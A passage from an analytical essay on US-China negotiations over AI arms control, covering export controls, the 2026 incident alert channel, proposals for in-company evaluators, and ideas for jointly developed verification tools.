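AI also weakens an assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model, that arming is a cost both sides would like to avoid. Unlike missiles, AI models earn money and may cure diseases, so a state that gave up some of their uses would lose some of those benefits. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge a similar gap in their theory. Between the world wars, banning all motor vehicles would have made armies easier to limit, but no country would have agreed to give them up.

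Some states would rather keep a national lead than negotiate over inspections, and refusing inspection also hides their weaknesses from rivals. They can instead use export controls on chips, which don't require them to admit foreign inspectors. Anthropic has advocated such controls, though its CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants coordination with authoritarian states, so export controls and coordination can coexist. Fewer chips abroad would also mean fewer hidden running copies.

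Export controls make it harder to count chips later, because if China declared every chip it had, it would expose the smuggled ones and their suppliers. Any lead the controls provide also does nothing to restrain whoever holds it, and it may not last long, since downloadable models trail the frontier by a few months.

### Where the talks stand

Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Beijing announced them as a formal result of that month's summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have reason to worry about revealing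 such information, and inspectors would learn far more of it than diplomats would.

In September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The proposal didn't include chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two presidents met in Washington days later and didn't sign a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*), but their governments agreed to set up the warning channel (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Two months later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

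Bessent said on 10 November that the countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to the same report. When the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

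None of these measures would put a foreign inspector in a data centre. An alert channel carries only what the sender chooses to report, and neither side can check from abroad whether a human made a military decision. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the governments have so far chosen steps that expose almost nothing and allow little verification. New American restrictions on AI chips around the time of the Shenzhen summit, described in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), make an early move to inspections less likely.

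Amodei called in November for American legislation that would include placing evaluators inside AI companies. They would work under American law and could catch a company that was deceiving its own government. But Beijing would regard them as part of the state being inspected and not as foreign verification, since the American government could order a secret copy of a model and tell them to keep quiet. Their records might help a later inspector if the record-keeping began before anyone had a reason to falsify it.

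Joint technical work could start without either side opening a sensitive site. Shih and colleagues discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests offers a precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and trying out monitoring methods, many of which became part of the treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for another twenty-year effort, and suggests short rounds of testing in which each side measures what a tool can detect and what sensitive information it reveals. These tests could use a model that anyone can download, so neither side would have to risk exposing its own weights.
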